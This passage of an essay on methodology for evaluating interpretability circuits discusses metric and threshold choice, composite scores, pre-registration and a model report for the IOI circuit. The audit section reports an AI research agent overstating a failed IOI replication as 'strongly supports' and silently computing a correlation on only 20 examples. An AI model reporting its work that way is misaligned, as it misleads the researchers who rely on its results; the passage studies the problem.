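Both 2026 studies chose a metric after looking at data. Punzo and colleagues compared three ways of measuring a model's preference: the average over all the nouns, the average over only the highest-scoring nouns, and a difference in probabilities. They chose the first because it separated the two kinds of sentence consistently across models. They chose it before searching for circuits, so they could not have picked it because it gave the best circuit.

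However, the choice of metric did affect the test set. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the full model had the right preference on both sentences, 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs depending on the model. Another metric would have kept different pairs. Their scores therefore apply to the model's successes, as they acknowledge, and don't measure whether the circuits reproduce its mistakes.

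Researchers should be allowed to look at some data before choosing a metric, because a metric can have faults that only appear in use. They can develop the metric on one set of prompts or models, settle on a final version, and then report the result on another set. If the metric fails after that, they should report the original result as well as any replacement. Moving a measure to an appendix is reasonable if the main text explains why, as Jia and colleagues do.

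Thresholds need the same treatment, since a researcher who sees a score of 0.83 can then set the pass mark at 0.80. Punzo and colleagues took their selection procedure from earlier work, which made it hard to adjust their threshold to the results. But no theory justifies treating 85% as enough. The missing 15% may not matter for comparing models, but it may contain the cause of a mistake that someone is investigating.

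A threshold also hides uncertainty. If a circuit scores 0.86 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.90, the best estimate is above a threshold of 0.85, but the true score could be below it. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. Reporting circuit size at several thresholds also lets readers choose the one that suits their needs.

### Combining measures into one score

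Researchers can also combine several measures instead of choosing one. ICH E9 allows composite variables if researchers fix the method of combination in advance, but the result can still be hard to interpret. Suppose one circuit scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.45 for completeness, and another scores 0.70 for both. Both average 0.70, even though the first reproduces the behaviour well but misses important components, and the second is mediocre in both respects.

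Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that a single score is unsuitable for ranking explanations because quality has several independent dimensions, and plausibility and faithfulness are their example. If someone replaces a system with another that reaches the same answers differently, an explanation of the old system is just as plausible as before but is not faithful to the new one.

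Their main case is the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a dataset in which a system answers a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by a joint score that combines joint precision and joint recall. Joint precision is the precision of the answer multiplied by the precision of the selected sentences, and joint recall is calculated the same way. A perfect answer with half of its selected sentences wrong therefore gets the same joint precision as a half-right answer with perfect support, although a user would regard these as different faults.

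Schuff and colleagues tested the leaderboard's scores by asking crowdworkers to rate ten real systems and five artificial ones. The scores correlated poorly with the ratings and became less informative the more researchers used them as targets. One of the artificial systems always gave the correct answer and selected every sentence in all ten source articles as support. Such an explanation can't miss a relevant sentence, just as a circuit containing the whole model can't have a faithfulness below 1. In both cases, researchers need to report the explanation's size alongside the score.

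The evidence from HotpotQA concerns how useful explanations seem to people, and Schuff and colleagues assume the explanations are faithful. The argument about independent dimensions still applies to circuits, and MIB's organisers kept CPR and CMD separate for a similar reason.

Researchers can accept this argument and still name a primary metric. A ranking reduces everything about an explanation to one position, but researchers use a primary metric to judge only one claim, and they still report the other measures alongside it. If a claim has two parts, such as that a circuit is both faithful and complete, they can require it to pass on both. Requiring both makes success by chance less likely, whereas accepting a pass on either makes it more likely.

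### An audit of 30 projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) offers some evidence on how researchers report their results in practice. It describes an AI agent that audits a research project by reading its report, running its code and applying a checklist. The agent audited 30 interpretability projects, but only ten were by human researchers, who had released the code repositories with their papers. An AI research agent had produced the other 20, of which ten were replications of published work, including the IOI circuit, and ten were investigations of open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

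| Area | What the audit checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, effects are not trivial, choices have reasons, main results come with a measure of uncertainty, and an AI-run project does what its instructions asked |
| Reproducibility | The code runs, computes what it should and has no redundant or irrelevant parts, and a second run reaches the same conclusions with numbers within 5% |
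| Generalisation | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model and one in new data, and any new method works on a similar task |

The most common failure in the first area was in reporting uncertainty. In 80% of the projects, the main results had no adequate error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. All 20 of the AI agent's projects failed this check, compared with four of the ten human ones, so the figure doesn't show that 80% of interpretability papers lack such measures. The human projects were also few and not a random sample, but four failures among ten published projects is still a poor result for such a basic requirement.

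Some failures concerned the main result. In the IOI replication, the AI agent's circuit had an average logit difference of −4.2% of the model's, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The agent nevertheless wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In a replication on acronyms, the agent measured its main correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the auditor got 0.72 on the full dataset. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. Specifying a pass mark, a sample size and a random control in the original plan would have made all three problems obvious.

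Bai and colleagues compared the audit with reviews by three human experts from the author team, one per project. The auditor found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts identified and 51 that they missed. Agreement was above 80% overall and at least 90% on most of the consistency checks, which include the one on uncertainty. It was only 30% to 40% on whether code was redundant, mainly because the experts and the auditor interpreted the rule differently. The audit's finding that over 90% of projects had a reproducibility failure is less alarming than it sounds, because one piece of code that crashes counts as a failure even if the researcher fixed the error in the next step.

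### Writing predictions down first

Auditors can find a missing error bar, but they usually can't tell whether a researcher chose the metric after seeing the results. Pre-registration makes this visible. In June 2026, Li and Sreedhar published a full list of their advance predictions in *Natural Ungrokking*. They studied how a small language model learns during training that "Sue cried because" should continue with "she", and then loses the rule. Researchers could use the same kind of list in studies of circuit faithfulness.

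Of the 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were "unscoreable". A prediction is unscoreable if the test itself did not work, according to conditions that the researchers also wrote down in advance. There were two such conditions:

- The measuring instrument has to work. One measure tracked how strongly the model preferred the rule to a competing habit, and the researchers discarded a training run if that preference never became large enough to measure reliably.
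- The intervention has to be specific. If an edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities, its effect on the rule didn't count.

In one experiment, the researchers reversed 64.5% of the evidence for the pronoun rule, and the model lost the rule in all three training runs, as they had predicted. But the edit also harmed two unrelated abilities in two of the runs, so under the second condition they recorded the prediction as unscoreable.

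The unscoreable category prevents a broken test from counting as evidence either way, but researchers could abuse it to hide failures. Writing the conditions for it beforehand limits the abuse, because a researcher can't invent a fault in the test after an unwelcome result. Readers still need the counts of successes, failures and unscoreable predictions to judge the result. The success rate is 22 out of 34 (65%) among scoreable predictions and 22 out of 42 (52%) among all predictions.

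Li and Sreedhar also registered seven falsifiers, results that would count against a whole part of their account rather than a single prediction. Two occurred. In one, no amount of added evidence brought the lost rule back, so the researchers concluded that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. They kept their predictions in a dated version-control record and released it with the code. Such a record is better than an unsupported promise but weaker than an entry in an independent registry, because its owner can rewrite it.

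In circuit studies, a normalised score is unscoreable if the full model barely outperforms the empty circuit, and error agreement is unscoreable if the model makes only a few mistakes. The animacy circuits' faithfulness on sentences without matched counterfactuals is also unscoreable, and a blank in that column would have been more accurate than the original values.

### A report on the IOI circuit

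The handmade IOI circuit is a good example for a complete report because many researchers have tested it. The figures come from different tests, so the table separates the original result from later ones and marks the gaps.

| Item | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With all MLPs running, 26 attention heads reproduce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the recipient's name over the giver's | – |
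| Primary metric | Circuit's average logit difference ÷ model's: 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87% | A pass mark set in advance |
| Ablation | Heads outside the circuit, replaced at each position with averages over three-name prompts from the same template | – |
| Circuit size | 26 of 144 heads; 1.1% of head-position pairs | – |
| Held-out prompts | – | A score on sentence templates set aside before the search |
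| Uncertainty | The middle half of the scores on individual prompts spans up to 50 percentage points | A confidence interval for the 87% |
| Secondary: completeness | The largest gap found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference | The largest gap over all subsets |
| Secondary: whole output | KL divergence of 0.44, in a later test that ablated connections on one template | KL divergence in the original test |
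| Secondary: mistakes | 15.2% error agreement under mean ablation, in a later test | – |
| Secondary: random control | More faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits, in a later test | The score of random sets of 26 heads in the original test |
| Result that would overturn the claim | – | Any such result named in advance |

The claim is narrow because the primary metric measures only the choice between two names and the ablation was done only on whole heads. The error agreement results already contradict the broader claim that the circuit explains GPT-2's mistakes on the task as well as its successes.

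New sentence templates could fill the two most important gaps, the held-out score and the confidence interval. A researcher would write the templates without looking at how the circuit performs on them, run the original test, and calculate the ratio of the average logit differences. To get the interval, the researcher would bootstrap the templates, recalculate the ratio for each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap would resample whole templates instead of single prompts because prompts from one template share their wording and the order of the names. For the same reason, 10,000 prompts from 15 templates provide much less evidence about new sentences than 10,000 independent prompts would.

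The researcher has to decide what goes in the last row before running the test. For example, the claim could fail if the lower end of the interval is below 80%, or if more than 5% of random sets of 26 heads score at least as close to 100% as the circuit does. An upper limit, such as 120%, would also make the claim fail if the circuit exaggerated the model's preference too much. If GPT-2 itself showed little preference for the right name on the new templates, the result couldn't be scored. These limits are judgements, and another researcher might reasonably choose stricter ones. The existing results can't fairly test the claim against any of these limits, because anyone setting them now already knows the 87% score.
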